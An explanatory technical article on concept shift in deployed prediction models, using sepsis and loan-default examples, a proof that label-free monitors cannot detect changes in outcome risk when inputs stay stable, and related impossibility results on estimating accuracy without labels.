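# Concept shift with stable inputs and the limits of monitoring without outcome labels

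## What a monitor sees and what can change

Concept shift is a change in the relationship between the information a prediction model receives and the outcome it predicts. A bank's model may use income, debts and payment history to estimate whether a loan applicant will default. A hospital's model may use blood tests and vital signs to estimate whether a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Developers fit such models to past cases with known outcomes, then run them on new cases whose outcomes are not yet known. If people with the same income and debts start to default more often, the applications may look exactly as they did before, but the bank's model will keep giving the old estimates, which are now too low.

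Organisations try to catch failures by monitoring, which means collecting data from the running system and comparing them with a baseline. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources on the practice, from conference papers to the websites of monitoring tools. Changes in a model's inputs and changes in its outputs were among the properties covered most. Only two sources covered changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, fewer than for any other property. The review counted publications and products rather than deployments, so the share of companies that check the relationship could be higher. The data available to a monitor probably explain part of the imbalance in coverage.

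### What the system logs, and when

X is the inputs of a single case and Y is its outcome, which is 1 if the loan defaults or the patient has sepsis and 0 if not. The deployed predictor is a function f that turns X into a score f(X), often an estimate of the probability that Y = 1. A cut-off turns the score into a decision, such as flagging every patient who scores above 0.5.

The system can log the input X and the score f(X) as soon as the model has run, but the outcome Y usually takes longer. A loan needs months to go bad, and fifteen of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed report true outcomes that arrive late, never arrive, or disappear because someone acted on the prediction. Until outcomes arrive, the people running the model have only inputs and scores. Monitoring a model through those alone is called label-free monitoring, since a recorded outcome is called a "label" in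 machine learning. Label-free monitors lack outcomes from the period they are watching, but they can still use older ones. Their designers often keep a reference set of labelled cases from training or validation and compare recent cases with it.

### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination of inputs and outcome. It splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

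The input distribution, P(X), is how often each combination of input values reaches the model. P(Y|X) is the probability of each outcome given those inputs, and a probability score estimates P(Y=1|X) as it was in the training data. Together, P(X) and P(Y|X) give the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. That distribution can also be split into P(Y), how common each outcome is, and P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs within each outcome class. Researchers define the kinds of shift by which of these factors change and which stay the same.

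Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones. The patient population changes, but patients with a given set of test results have the same chance of each outcome as before.

Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard example of seasonal flu. In winter a larger share of the people in a waiting room have flu, but its symptoms are the same as at other times of year.

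Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). For example, a customer who used to enjoy a shop's weekly newsletter may now want it treated as spam, so the correct label changes even though the shop still sends the same sort of email. A revised clinical guideline can likewise attach a different diagnosis to the same test results.

These definitions overlap. Bayes' rule says that P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X), and Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, point out that a change in any one of these terms forces a change in at least one other. Label shift therefore alters P(Y|X) as well. For example, a cough is more likely to mean flu during flu season. But label shift also changes the inputs, because more flu patients means more coughs and fevers in the log. With two outcome classes, P(X) can stay the same under label shift only if the inputs have the same distribution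 in both classes, and then no model could use them to tell the classes apart. Concept shift with stable inputs, in which P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not, causes the most trouble for monitoring.

### Competing names

Authors disagree about what to call these changes, so a vendor who offers "drift detection" may mean any of them. The terms vary partly because "shift" comes from work that compares a fixed training set with a fixed test set, while "drift" comes from work on data streams, where cases arrive one after another. Bayram and colleagues credit Moreno-Torres and colleagues with the first attempt to standardize the terms, in 2012. That scheme used "dataset shift" as the umbrella term for covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept drift. Two years later, in what became the field's most cited survey, Gama and colleagues defined a "concept" as the whole joint distribution at a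 given time. Under that definition, any change in the distribution counts as concept drift, including a change in the inputs alone.

"Concept drift" is still used in both a broad and a narrow sense. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, use it for any change in the distribution that generates the data, and divide it into real drift, a change in P(Y|X), and virtual drift, a change in P(X). They add that other authors call virtual drift "data drift" and keep "concept drift" for real drift. This narrower sense is common in recent engineering work. For example, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses "feature drift" for a change in P(X) and "concept drift" for a change in P(Y|X).

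| Name | What changes | What stays the same | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Input distribution | Chance of each outcome given the inputs | Virtual drift, data drift, feature drift |
| Label shift | How common each outcome is | Inputs within each outcome class | Prior probability shift, class prior shift |
| Concept shift | Chance of each outcome given the inputs | Nothing in particular | Real drift, real concept drift, concept drift |
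| Concept shift with stable inputs | Chance of each outcome given the inputs | Input distribution | Actual drift; sometimes just "concept shift" or "concept drift" |

Dolin and colleagues define concept drift as occurring with stable inputs, whereas many other authors allow the inputs to change too. "Label drift" can also mean a change in the model's own predictions rather than in true outcomes, which is how Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) use it in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues call this "prediction drift" and warn that it does not by itself show that a model has got worse.

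### What accuracy, PPV and calibration depend on

Accuracy is the share of a model's decisions that are correct. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that have the outcome. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of cases with a score of 0.8 have the outcome.

Dolin and colleagues write a model's performance as a function of two things, the model f and the joint distribution. For accuracy, with d(x) standing for the decision the model reaches on input x, the formula is

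accuracy = Σ P(x) · P(Y = d(x) | x)

where the sum runs over all input values x. Each term multiplies how common an input is by how often the decision on it is right. PPV is an average of P(Y=1|x) over the flagged inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. Calibration involves the same kind of average over inputs that share a score. All three measures therefore depend on both P(X) and P(Y|X), and a monitor without recent outcomes has data on only one of them.

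In a hypothetical example, a model sorts patients into a low group, which gets a score of 0.1, and a high group, which gets a score of 0.6 and a flag. At launch, 20% of patients fall into the high group, and the scores match the observed rates exactly.

| Situation | Share of patients in high group | Event rate, low / high group | Accuracy | PPV | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 20% | 10% / 60% | 84% | 60% | Exact |
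| Covariate shift: fewer high-group patients | 10% | 10% / 60% | 87% | 60% | Exact |
| Label shift: event twice as common | 30% | 23% / 80% | 78% | 80% | Both scores too low |
| Concept shift with stable inputs | 20% | 10% / 30% | 78% | 30% | High score too high |

Under the covariate shift, the mix of patients changes and accuracy goes up, so a monitor that tracks the mix would raise an alarm over an improvement. Under the concept shift, the risk in the high group has halved, perhaps because of a new treatment, and half of the flags that used to be right are now wrong. Yet 20% of patients still score 0.6 and 80% still score 0.1, as at launch. Accuracy alone does not distinguish the label shift from the concept shift. It falls to 78% under both, but PPV rises under the label shift and halves under the concept shift. Performance measures also diverge in practice. Guan and colleagues cite a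 study that followed seven models of acute kidney injury for nine years and found that they still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but their calibration deteriorated.

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) compared 15 existing label-free monitoring signals on real datasets. They applied the signals to tabular foundation models, which are networks that classify the rows of a new table from labelled examples without retraining. Each signal was set to give false alarms 5% of the time. On one dataset, Adult Income, the shifted data were easier to classify and accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points, yet 12 of the 15 signals raised an alarm every time.

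To test the opposite case, the same researchers swapped the class labels of the test rows in ten datasets and left the inputs unchanged. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points. They then measured how well their own monitor, which was more elaborate than the 15, separated the altered batches from normal ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the result stayed within 0.03 of its no-change baseline on nine of the ten datasets. The tenth, Covertype, differed only because the sampling procedure had slightly altered the inputs. Swapping labels wholesale is a far more severe change than a hospital or bank is likely to meet, but this makes the monitor's failure to detect it more telling, because a milder change would leave the inputs just as stable.

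Nguyen and colleagues also changed how common each class was. The monitor detected this change well on seven datasets, scoring 0.92 or more, but missed it on two datasets whose classes have heavily overlapping inputs. We would expect this if label shift is detectable only to the extent that it changes P(X).

Even when inputs shift, the size of the shift is a weak guide to how much the model's errors grow. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) reports a test in radio networks in which an input-drift detector flagged 43% of time windows in one harmless condition but only 13% in a condition where the model's errors had grown severely.

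### What label-free monitors compute

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) lists the evidence available without labels: changes in the inputs, changes in the scores, rising uncertainty, and disagreement between models. Most input monitors compare a recent window of cases with the reference set and raise an alarm when the distance between them passes a threshold. For a single numeric feature, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For many features at once, engineers use maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average position of the two samples in an abstract feature space, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution describes the other. They may also train a second classifier to tell recent cases from old ones; if it does no better than chance, it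 has found no shift. All of these methods work on scores as well as inputs. Uncertainty measures also summarise the scores. Confidence is the probability the model gives its top answer, entropy measures how evenly it spreads probability over the possible answers, and energy is a related quantity computed from the raw outputs before they are converted to probabilities.

Such signals can be very informative. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) compared 12 of them on image-recognition benchmarks by measuring how closely each one's relationship with true accuracy fit a straight line. In one set-up, the average fit (R², where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.88 to 0.99. But these benchmarks change the images, for instance by adding blur or noise, and keep the correct labels the same, so a blurred dog is still labelled a dog. High scores on them are therefore evidence only about changes in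 P(X), not P(Y|X).

Detectron, a disagreement method, trains a few extra models to disagree with the deployed model on the new cases while still agreeing with it on familiar ones. Disagreement is hard to achieve where the training data determine the answer, so if it comes easily, the training data probably did not cover cases like the new ones, and the deployed model's answers there deserve less trust. Nguyen and colleagues built a monitor on this principle. It distinguished harmful input changes from harmless ones better than the 15 simpler signals did, but it still raised false alarms on several datasets.

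Disagreement, distance and confidence are all computed from recent inputs, the models and old labelled data. None of these signals uses recent outcomes, and a short proof shows that none can respond to a change in P(Y|X) unless P(X) also changes.

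## Why no signal computed from inputs can register the change

Suppose a hospital's model reads the records of 10,000 patients and flags 1,000 of them as likely to develop sepsis. At launch, 60% of the flagged patients and 2% of the other 9,000 develop it. The model gives flagged patients a score of 0.6 and the rest a score of 0.02, so it is perfectly calibrated.

Two things could then go wrong. In Case A, the risk among flagged patients falls to 30% and nothing else changes. In Case B, that risk also falls to 30%, but the risk among unflagged patients rises to 5.33%. This could happen if the hospital moved nurses from its ordinary wards to watch the flagged patients. In both cases, the same kinds of patients arrive in the same proportions.

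| | At launch | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Risk among flagged patients (PPV) | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Risk among unflagged patients | 2% | 2% | 5.33% |
| Total outcomes | 780 | 480 | 780 |
| Share of outcomes flagged | 76.9% | 62.5% | 38.5% |
| Accuracy | 94.2% | 91.2% | 88.2% |
| Average confidence of the model | 94.2% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Average entropy of the scores | 0.22 bits | 0.22 bits | 0.22 bits |

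PPV halves in both cases, but accuracy falls twice as far in Case B. Case B is also harder to notice, because a hospital that counted its sepsis cases without linking them to the model's scores would see a drop from 780 to 480 in Case A and no change in Case B. At launch, the model's average confidence and its accuracy are both 94.2%. Some accuracy estimators rely on this match, but confidence stays at 94.2% while accuracy falls.

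### The proof

The last two rows of the table stay constant because they are computed without outcome labels. Every other label-free signal stays constant for the same reason, which can be proved in four steps.

1. A monitor looks at a window of n recent cases with inputs X₁, …, Xₙ. It computes a statistic T from those inputs, the model f and a set of older reference data R. The model's scores add nothing to this list, because f(X) is fixed once X is known. Recent outcomes are not on the list.
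2. The model and the reference data were in place before the window began, so only the new inputs can make T vary. If the cases are independent of one another, P(X) determines how likely each possible window is, and therefore the distribution of T.
3. Concept shift with stable inputs leaves P(X) as it was. T therefore has the same distribution after the shift as before it.
4. The monitor raises an alarm when T passes a threshold. The probability of this is also the same as before. A monitor set to give false alarms in 5% of windows will raise an alarm in 5% of windows after the shift.

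An alarm might still sound the day after the shift, but only by coincidence. A larger window does not help, because more cases only make the estimate of P(X) more precise, and P(X) has not changed. Combining several signals does not help either, because the combination is still a function of the inputs.

The proof applies only if the model is not retrained on recent outcomes, because retraining gives its new scores some information about those outcomes. The inputs must also stay stable. Outcomes can change later inputs, as when a patient who survived sepsis comes back with different blood tests, and a monitor then has something to detect. When cases depend on one another, the distribution of the whole window must stay the same.

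*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a study of models that rank company shares, states the same limit using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any single event. "The monitor raises an alarm" is an event, so a shift can raise the alarm rate by no more than the distance between the old and new distributions of the input window. If that distance is zero, no monitor can beat chance. The limit also matters when the inputs change slightly. For independent cases, the distance for a window of n cases is at most n times the distance for one case. If the distance for one case is 0.0001, the shift can raise the alarm rate on a window of 100 cases from 5% to at most 6%, whatever test the monitor uses.

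A monitor that sees only inputs cannot detect the change because it lacks the outcome Y, not because its tests are weak. According to the same paper's summary of 2020 work by Hinder and colleagues, universal detectors exist under broad conditions for changes in the data that a monitor does have.

The proof fails at its first step if the window includes recent outcomes. Dolin and colleagues first test for label shift and, if they find none, test for concept shift by comparing the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes at two times. In Case B the first test would find nothing, because 7.8% of patients have the outcome both before and after the change. The second could find the change, because it would compare 600 outcomes among flagged patients with 300. Dolin and colleagues add that heuristics or auxiliary models could supply substitutes for scarce labels, but these help only if they draw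 on information beyond X. If an auxiliary model uses only the same inputs, its labels are functions of X, and the proof applies to them too.

Even with outcome labels, tracking accuracy alone can miss a concept shift. Suppose the risk among 1,000 flagged patients falls from 60% to 51%, and the risk among 9,000 others falls from 2% to 1%. The model makes 90 fewer correct decisions among the flagged patients and 90 more among the others, so accuracy stays at 94.2%. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) analysed this gap between drift and a model's measured error in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*. According to the summary in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, they found that no universal detector of real drift can work from the error alone.

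### Applying the proof to common signals

Feature distances are the simplest case. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, a paper from American Express, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) split the training, reference and recent data into batches. They measure how far each training batch lies from a reference batch and from a recent batch, then test whether the two sets of distances differ on average. With stable inputs, both sets of distances have the same distribution. They state that without labels they can detect a change in P(X), or in both P(X) and P(Y|X), but not in P(Y|X) alone.

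Score distributions cause more confusion, because a probability score looks like a measurement of P(Y|X). *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) describes attempts to detect real drift by monitoring a classifier's output or its "posterior probability", which is another name for its estimate of P(Y|X). But the classifier learned that estimate in training, so a flagged patient in Case A still gets a score of 0.6 when the true risk is 0.3. Entropy has the same weakness, because a score of 0.6 has an entropy of 0.97 bits whether or not it is right.

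Margin density is the share of cases that fall near the model's decision boundary, where it is least sure of its answer. For a model that outputs probabilities, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, calculate it by counting the cases whose two class probabilities are close. The gap is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for flagged patients and 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 for the others. If a gap below 0.5 counts as close, 10% of patients fall in the margin at launch, in Case A, and in Case B.

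Student–teacher methods add a second model. In *STUDD*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2021) train a "student" to predict the outputs of the deployed model, the "teacher", and then monitor how often the student is wrong. They hypothesise that a change in P(Y|X) will disrupt the match between the two. But neither model receives outcomes after training, so the distribution of the student's error rate stays the same as long as the input distribution does. The researchers write that without labels they can use only P(X) to detect change.

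Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) describe a disagreement method called D3M in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. D3M samples many variants of the deployed model and records the highest rate at which any variant disagrees with the original on a batch of cases. It raises an alarm when this rate is unusually high compared with rates on familiar data. On the benchmark datasets, they set the threshold so that familiar data would exceed it about 10% of the time. If the inputs are stable, the alarm rate stays at about 10% however the outcomes change. Their proof that disagreement tracks real deterioration assumes that each input has the same correct answer in deployment as in training, which rules out concept shift.

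*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* gives a more hopeful assessment of disagreement between models, calling it the most promising signal of fraud that leaves the input distribution apparently unchanged. Disagreement may well reveal a new combination of ordinary values that a monitor checking one feature at a time would miss, but in that case P(X) has changed and only appeared stable. If P(X) is the same, a fixed set of models will disagree as often as before.

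### How a hidden variable produces the effect

The same patients, with the same test results, could have a different risk. One common reason is that the risk also depends on something the model does not receive. Kmieciak and Stefanowski (2011), in *Semi-supervised approach to handle sudden concept drift in Enron data*, credit this explanation to Widmer and Kubat, who wrote in 1996 about variables that change over time and are hidden from the learning algorithm.

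Call the hidden variable U. The risk for a given X is then an average over the values of U:

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X,u) · P(u|X)

where the sum runs over all values u. P(Y|X,u) is the risk when both X and U are known, and P(u|X) is how common each value of U is among cases with inputs X. A change in either factor can change P(Y|X), and neither factor appears in P(X).

For example, let U be whether a flagged patient receives a treatment. Flagged patients have a 70% risk without it and a 20% risk with it. At launch, 20% of them receive it, so the average risk is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. Later, 80% receive it, and the average falls to 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%. This is Case A. The treatment works as well as before and the patients are no different on arrival, but more of them are treated, and the model's inputs don't record that.

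If the hospital also monitors U, any reasonable input monitor would detect the change, because the number of treated patients among the 1,000 flagged rises from 200 to 800. The change is a concept shift for X alone but a covariate shift for X and U together. A model trained with U would have learned the two risks separately and would still be calibrated. However, doctors may choose the treatment after the model has run, in which case the model could not use U but the monitor still could.

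Recording U works here because P(u|X) changed. If the treatment stopped working or the hospital adopted a new definition of sepsis, P(Y|X,u) would change instead, and the proof would apply again with (X, U) in place of X. Recording more variables therefore makes more changes detectable, but it cannot make all of them detectable.

### What the experiments add

A proof about perfectly stable inputs does not show how useful label-free detectors are when inputs change. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Change with Delayed Labeling*, asked which changes can be detected before labels arrive. Krempl and Spiliopoulou (2013), in *Learning from Evolving Feature and Label Streams*, summarise the answer as being that detection is possible if the change in P(X) is related to the change in P(Y|X). Žliobaitė compared the model's outputs in two windows using three standard statistical tests. Cerqueira and colleagues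 report that these experiments detected concept drift. This is consistent with the proof, since the distribution of a fixed model's outputs can change only if the distribution of its inputs does.

Later researchers built many more detectors. *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) analysed ten algorithms that never use labels and ran seven of them on eleven real data streams. The other three were too slow or depended on chance. It recommends three detectors, depending on which measure matters to the user. One trains a classifier to tell old cases from new, one turns the data into images and compares them, and one fits a mixture of bell curves to the old data and checks how well the new data match.

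Lukats and colleagues state that detectors which observe only the features cannot find a change in P(Y|X) unless a covariate shift comes with it. They also excluded 21 of their initial 61 publications on unsupervised detection because the methods needed labels at some stage. A detector called "unsupervised" may therefore still require labelled training data, but those labels do not help it after deployment unless new outcomes arrive.

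Their benchmark could not have measured how often the detectors miss such changes. Only one of the eleven streams came with a record of when drift occurred. For the others, the researchers judged each detector partly by the performance of a classifier running alongside it, a measure known to favour detectors that raise frequent alarms. A high rank in the benchmark is some reason to prefer one detector of input changes over another, but no reason to expect any of them to catch Case A.

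The most direct test, in Oleg Solozobov's *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, used 1.37 million loans made through the US lender Lending Club between 2008 and 2018. Solozobov trained a simple model on the 2008 loans and ran four monitors on each later year. Two of them used the population stability index, one on the features and one on the scores. This index compares the share of cases in each range of values with the share in the reference data. The other two monitors tracked entropy and confidence.

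To simulate a concept shift, Solozobov flipped the recorded outcomes of 3% of the loans in 2009, changing defaults to repayments and repayments to defaults. The share reached 25% in 2013 and stayed there. He left the features unchanged. In all ten years, all four monitors gave exactly the same readings as they did without the flips.

This result follows by construction, because a program that never reads the outcome column returns the same numbers whatever the column contains. The paper itself calls the exercise a "structural verification". The test confirms that no outcomes leaked into the monitoring code, but it does not measure how often real borrowers start to default more while their applications look the same. The same limit applies to the zero response in the companion study, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which used 590,540 online transactions. That study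 does give a reason to expect such shifts in fraud, where attackers may deliberately copy the statistical profile of legitimate purchases.

Two other comparisons in the Lending Club test are more useful to someone running a monitor. Solozobov added random noise to three features in one scenario, and in another he added the same noise and flipped up to 20% of the outcomes. The readings were identical, so an alarm about the inputs did not indicate whether the relationship between inputs and outcomes had also changed. Even with no simulated shift, borrowers changed so much after 2008 that all four monitors were above their thresholds in every year from 2012. Flipping a quarter of the outcomes would not have changed that. The proof covers these cases too, because however P(X) changes, the readings depend on that change and not on P(Y|X).

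### Conformal blindness is a different problem

Solozobov also cites a result called "conformal blindness" as a formal statement of this limit, but that result concerns changes in the inputs that leave P(Y|X) intact.

Conformal prediction gives each case a set of plausible answers and guarantees how often the set includes the true one. The guarantee assumes that the order of the cases carries no information, which is false if the data change over time. Statisticians can check this assumption with a conformal test martingale. They score how typical each new case is, including its true outcome, and convert the scores into p-values, which should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the assumption holds. The martingale tracks the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets that the p-values are not evenly spread. If the winnings grow very large, the assumption is probably false.

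In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) constructed a large change that this test cannot detect. X and Y start as normally distributed variables with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The mean of X then jumps to 20 and the mean of Y to 10. On a scatter plot, the old and new data form two separate clouds, yet the winnings do not grow. A much smaller jump, to a mean of 2 for both variables, pushes the winnings above 10²⁵⁵.

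The test misses the large jump because the regression line does not change. The expected value of Y is half of X both before and after the jump, so P(Y|X) is the same and this is a pure covariate shift. The prediction intervals remain valid and become no wider. After the smaller jump, the expected value of Y is half of X plus 1, so the relationship has changed and the test responds. In conformal blindness, then, a test that has the true outcomes misses a harmless change in the inputs, whereas label-free monitors miss a harmful change in the outcomes because they have no outcome data.

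Hallberg Szabadváry's *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) proves that, for independent data, no test built on a given score can detect a shift that leaves the score's distribution unchanged. In the paper's demonstration, the score is a digit classifier's confidence in its top answer. The test did not respond when Hallberg Szabadváry replaced images of digits with images of letters chosen to have matching confidence. This score uses only the inputs, and the distribution of any such score stays the same when the input distribution does, so the theorem also covers concept shift with stable inputs. The score in an earlier paper, *Conformal Blindness*, uses Y as well, so a change in P(Y|X) will usually affect it.

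### The claim to track P(Y|X) without labels

Sethi and Kantardzic nevertheless present margin density as a way to "vicariously track changes to P(Y|X)". They reason that a robust classifier spreads its weight over many predictive features. If drift disturbs only some of these features, they begin to point to different answers, and more cases end up near the boundary. A change in an irrelevant feature has little effect on the number of such cases. On six datasets with artificially induced drift and four from cybersecurity, the method gave significantly fewer false alarms than detectors that monitor the features directly, and performed about as well as a detector with full access to labels.

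These good results support using margin density to separate harmful input changes from harmless ones. But the argument assumes that whatever changes the relationship between inputs and labels also changes the inputs, as when spammers adopt a new trick that requires new wording. Sethi and Kantardzic acknowledge that methods based on feature distributions are unsuitable when P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not. The same restriction must apply to their own method, though they do not say so, because margin density is also calculated from the features and a fixed model.

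The inputs and P(Y|X) change together in some domains but not in others, and unlabelled data cannot show which is true of a given domain. A spam filter's operators may have years of labelled attacks showing that new tactics usually change the wording. A hospital that has just adopted a new treatment has no such record. A month without alarms is as likely in Case B as when nothing has changed. Methods that estimate a model's accuracy without labels also need an assumption about how P(Y|X) can change.

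## What has been proved about estimating accuracy without labels

Several research groups have designed methods that estimate a deployed model's current accuracy from unlabelled cases. Unlike an alarm, such a method produces a figure that a hospital could put in a monthly report. The figure is trustworthy only if accuracy is identifiable, which means that the observable distributions and the assumptions together allow only one value for it.

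### When accuracy is identifiable

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, consider an analyst who knows the exact joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in the old period and the exact P(X) in the new one, which is more than anyone knows in practice. Their Proposition 1 states that this analyst can identify an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new period if and only if these two distributions, plus any assumptions about the shift, leave only one possible P(Y|X) for that period.

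The "if" half follows from the formula for accuracy, which averages the chance of a correct decision over all inputs. Anyone who knows P(X) and P(Y|X) can calculate that average for any classifier.

To prove the "only if" half, suppose that two versions of P(Y|X), P₁ and P₂, fit everything the analyst knows but differ on some inputs that actually occur. One possible classifier answers 0 wherever P₁ gives the higher chance of Y = 1, and 1 wherever P₁ gives the lower chance. On every input where the two versions differ, this classifier is wrong more often under P₁ than under P₂. Its accuracy therefore has two possible values, and the analyst cannot tell which is correct.

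The same problem arises with the sepsis model from the previous section, which is not a specially built classifier. It flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients, and its accuracy at launch is 94.2%. In Case B, where risk halves among flagged patients and rises among the others, accuracy falls to 88.2%, but the inputs are equally consistent with both figures.

The proposition concerns arbitrary classifiers, but the accuracy of a particular classifier is sometimes easier to determine. In the previous section's example of offsetting changes in risk, P(Y|X) changed but accuracy stayed at 94.2%. An analyst who knew that changes always cancel out like this could state the accuracy without knowing P(Y|X), but that would be an assumption about how P(Y|X) changes, and few hospitals would have grounds for it.

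### No estimator works for every kind of shift

Garg and colleagues conclude, as a corollary, that no single method of estimating accuracy can be right under every kind of shift. They illustrate this with two bell curves.

Suppose a blood marker averages −1 in healthy patients and +1 in ill ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and that half of the patients in the old period were ill. A model predicts illness when the marker is above 1. In the new period, the readings follow a mixture of the same two distributions, with 80% of the weight on the lower one and 20% on the upper one. An analyst who sees only these readings could explain them in two ways.

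- Under label shift, illness has become rarer. Only 20% of patients are ill, and the model's error rate is 11.8%.
- Under covariate shift, each marker reading carries the same risk as before, and low readings have become more common. About a third of patients are ill, and the error rate is 22.8%.

The old data and the new readings are identical in both cases, so any method that returns 11.8% is wrong under covariate shift, and any that returns 22.8% is wrong under label shift. A count of ill patients would help tell the two cases apart, but it requires outcomes, and more readings cannot replace it.

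Garg and colleagues write that the two error rates differ for every classifier. This is slightly too strong, because both rates are 15.9% when the cut-off is 0 instead of 1. The corollary still holds, because it requires only one classifier for which the rates differ.

### Earlier impossibility results

Research on domain adaptation had reached similar conclusions about training a classifier for a new setting, the "target", using labelled data from an old setting, the "source", and unlabelled data from the target. This problem is closely linked to estimating accuracy without labels, since anyone who could estimate every classifier's accuracy on the target could pick the best one.

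*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examined three assumptions that researchers had used to justify training a model in one setting for use in another: covariate shift, similar input distributions, and the existence of one rule that predicts well in both settings. The paper proved that covariate shift combined with only one of the other two does not guarantee that the model will predict well in the new setting.

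In the construction for similar inputs, all inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. The old cases fall on odd multiples of a tiny step, and all have the label 0. The new cases fall on even multiples. Any interval contains nearly the same share of old and new cases, so the two distributions look alike. Covariate shift also holds, though only because no exact value occurs in both periods. The new labels could be all 0 or all 1. Any classifier's error rates in these two situations add up to 100%, so it is wrong on at least half the new cases in one of them.

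This matters in practice because records with many numeric fields rarely repeat exactly. Ben-David and colleagues point out that if no input occurs in both samples, any pattern of labels is consistent with covariate shift.

They also tested reweighting, which gives more influence to old cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, and all new inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The learner must choose a cut-off, predicting 1 below it and 0 above it. Without reweighting, the best cut-off for the old data is 0.7, so the model predicts 0 for every new case. Reweighting counts only the old cases between 0.9 and 1, which all have label 1, so the cut-off moves to 1 and the model predicts 1 for every new case. This cuts the error rate from 100% to zero if the new cases still have label 1, but raises it from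 zero to 100% if their labels have changed to 0, and the learner receives the same data either way.

Even when covariate shift holds and the old and new inputs overlap well, a learner can need a very large amount of data. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) showed that the necessary sample size can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) gives a formula for one such lower bound. By this formula, a learner that wants at most 10% error with 90% confidence on a model with 40 yes/no inputs may need more than 800,000 cases, labelled and unlabelled combined. This holds even if every input is at least half as common in the old data as in the new, and even if the learner knows a very simple family of rules that contains a perfect one.

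Neural networks might have avoided this problem, because they can learn features whose distribution is the same in both settings. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the feature distributions match and the classifier has low error on the old data but still fails on the new data. Features with matching distributions are a form of stable input, so one would expect this failure from the previous section's proof.

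### Prediction sets that must be too large

Instead of estimating accuracy, a cautious designer might have the model output a prediction set, which lists every label that is still plausible for a case. A rule that lists all labels every time never misses the true one. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) worked out what a designer must give up to get this kind of safety when no new labels are available. They require the sets to include the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%, within each class.

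Their proof again uses two situations with identical inputs. For example, suppose 2,000 of a hospital's 10,000 patients have records that look nothing like sepsis, and 500 of the other patients have it. In the first situation, none of the 2,000 has sepsis. In the second, all of them do, perhaps because a new strain causes different symptoms. To catch 90% of sepsis cases in the second situation, a rule has to catch at least 2,250 out of 2,500. Even if it catches all 500 familiar cases, it must list sepsis for at least 1,750 of the 2,000 unusual ones. Because the inputs are the same, it will list sepsis just as often in the first situation, where all 1,750 of those entries are unnecessary.

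The general result covers both randomized and fixed rules. It does not rule out good sets built without new labels under covariate shift, label shift or some other stated link between the periods. Without such a link, a designer who lacks new labels must accept either sets that are needlessly large in some situations or sets that miss too many cases in others.

### What each assumption buys

All of these results allow accuracy to be estimated without labels when an assumption narrows down P(Y|X). Three assumptions are common, and each has its own estimator. We can compare them using the two-group model from the first section. At launch, 20% of patients are in its high group, where 60% have the event, and 80% are in its low group, where 10% do. The model's accuracy is 84%.

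Under **covariate shift**, analysts can estimate accuracy by importance weighting. They weight each old labelled case by the new frequency of its input divided by the old frequency. If the high group shrinks from 20% of patients to 10%, each old high-group case gets a weight of 0.5 and each low-group case a weight of 1.125. The weighted accuracy is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 90% = 87%, which is correct under covariate shift. The method needs overlap, because a type of patient who never appeared in the old data has no cases to weight.

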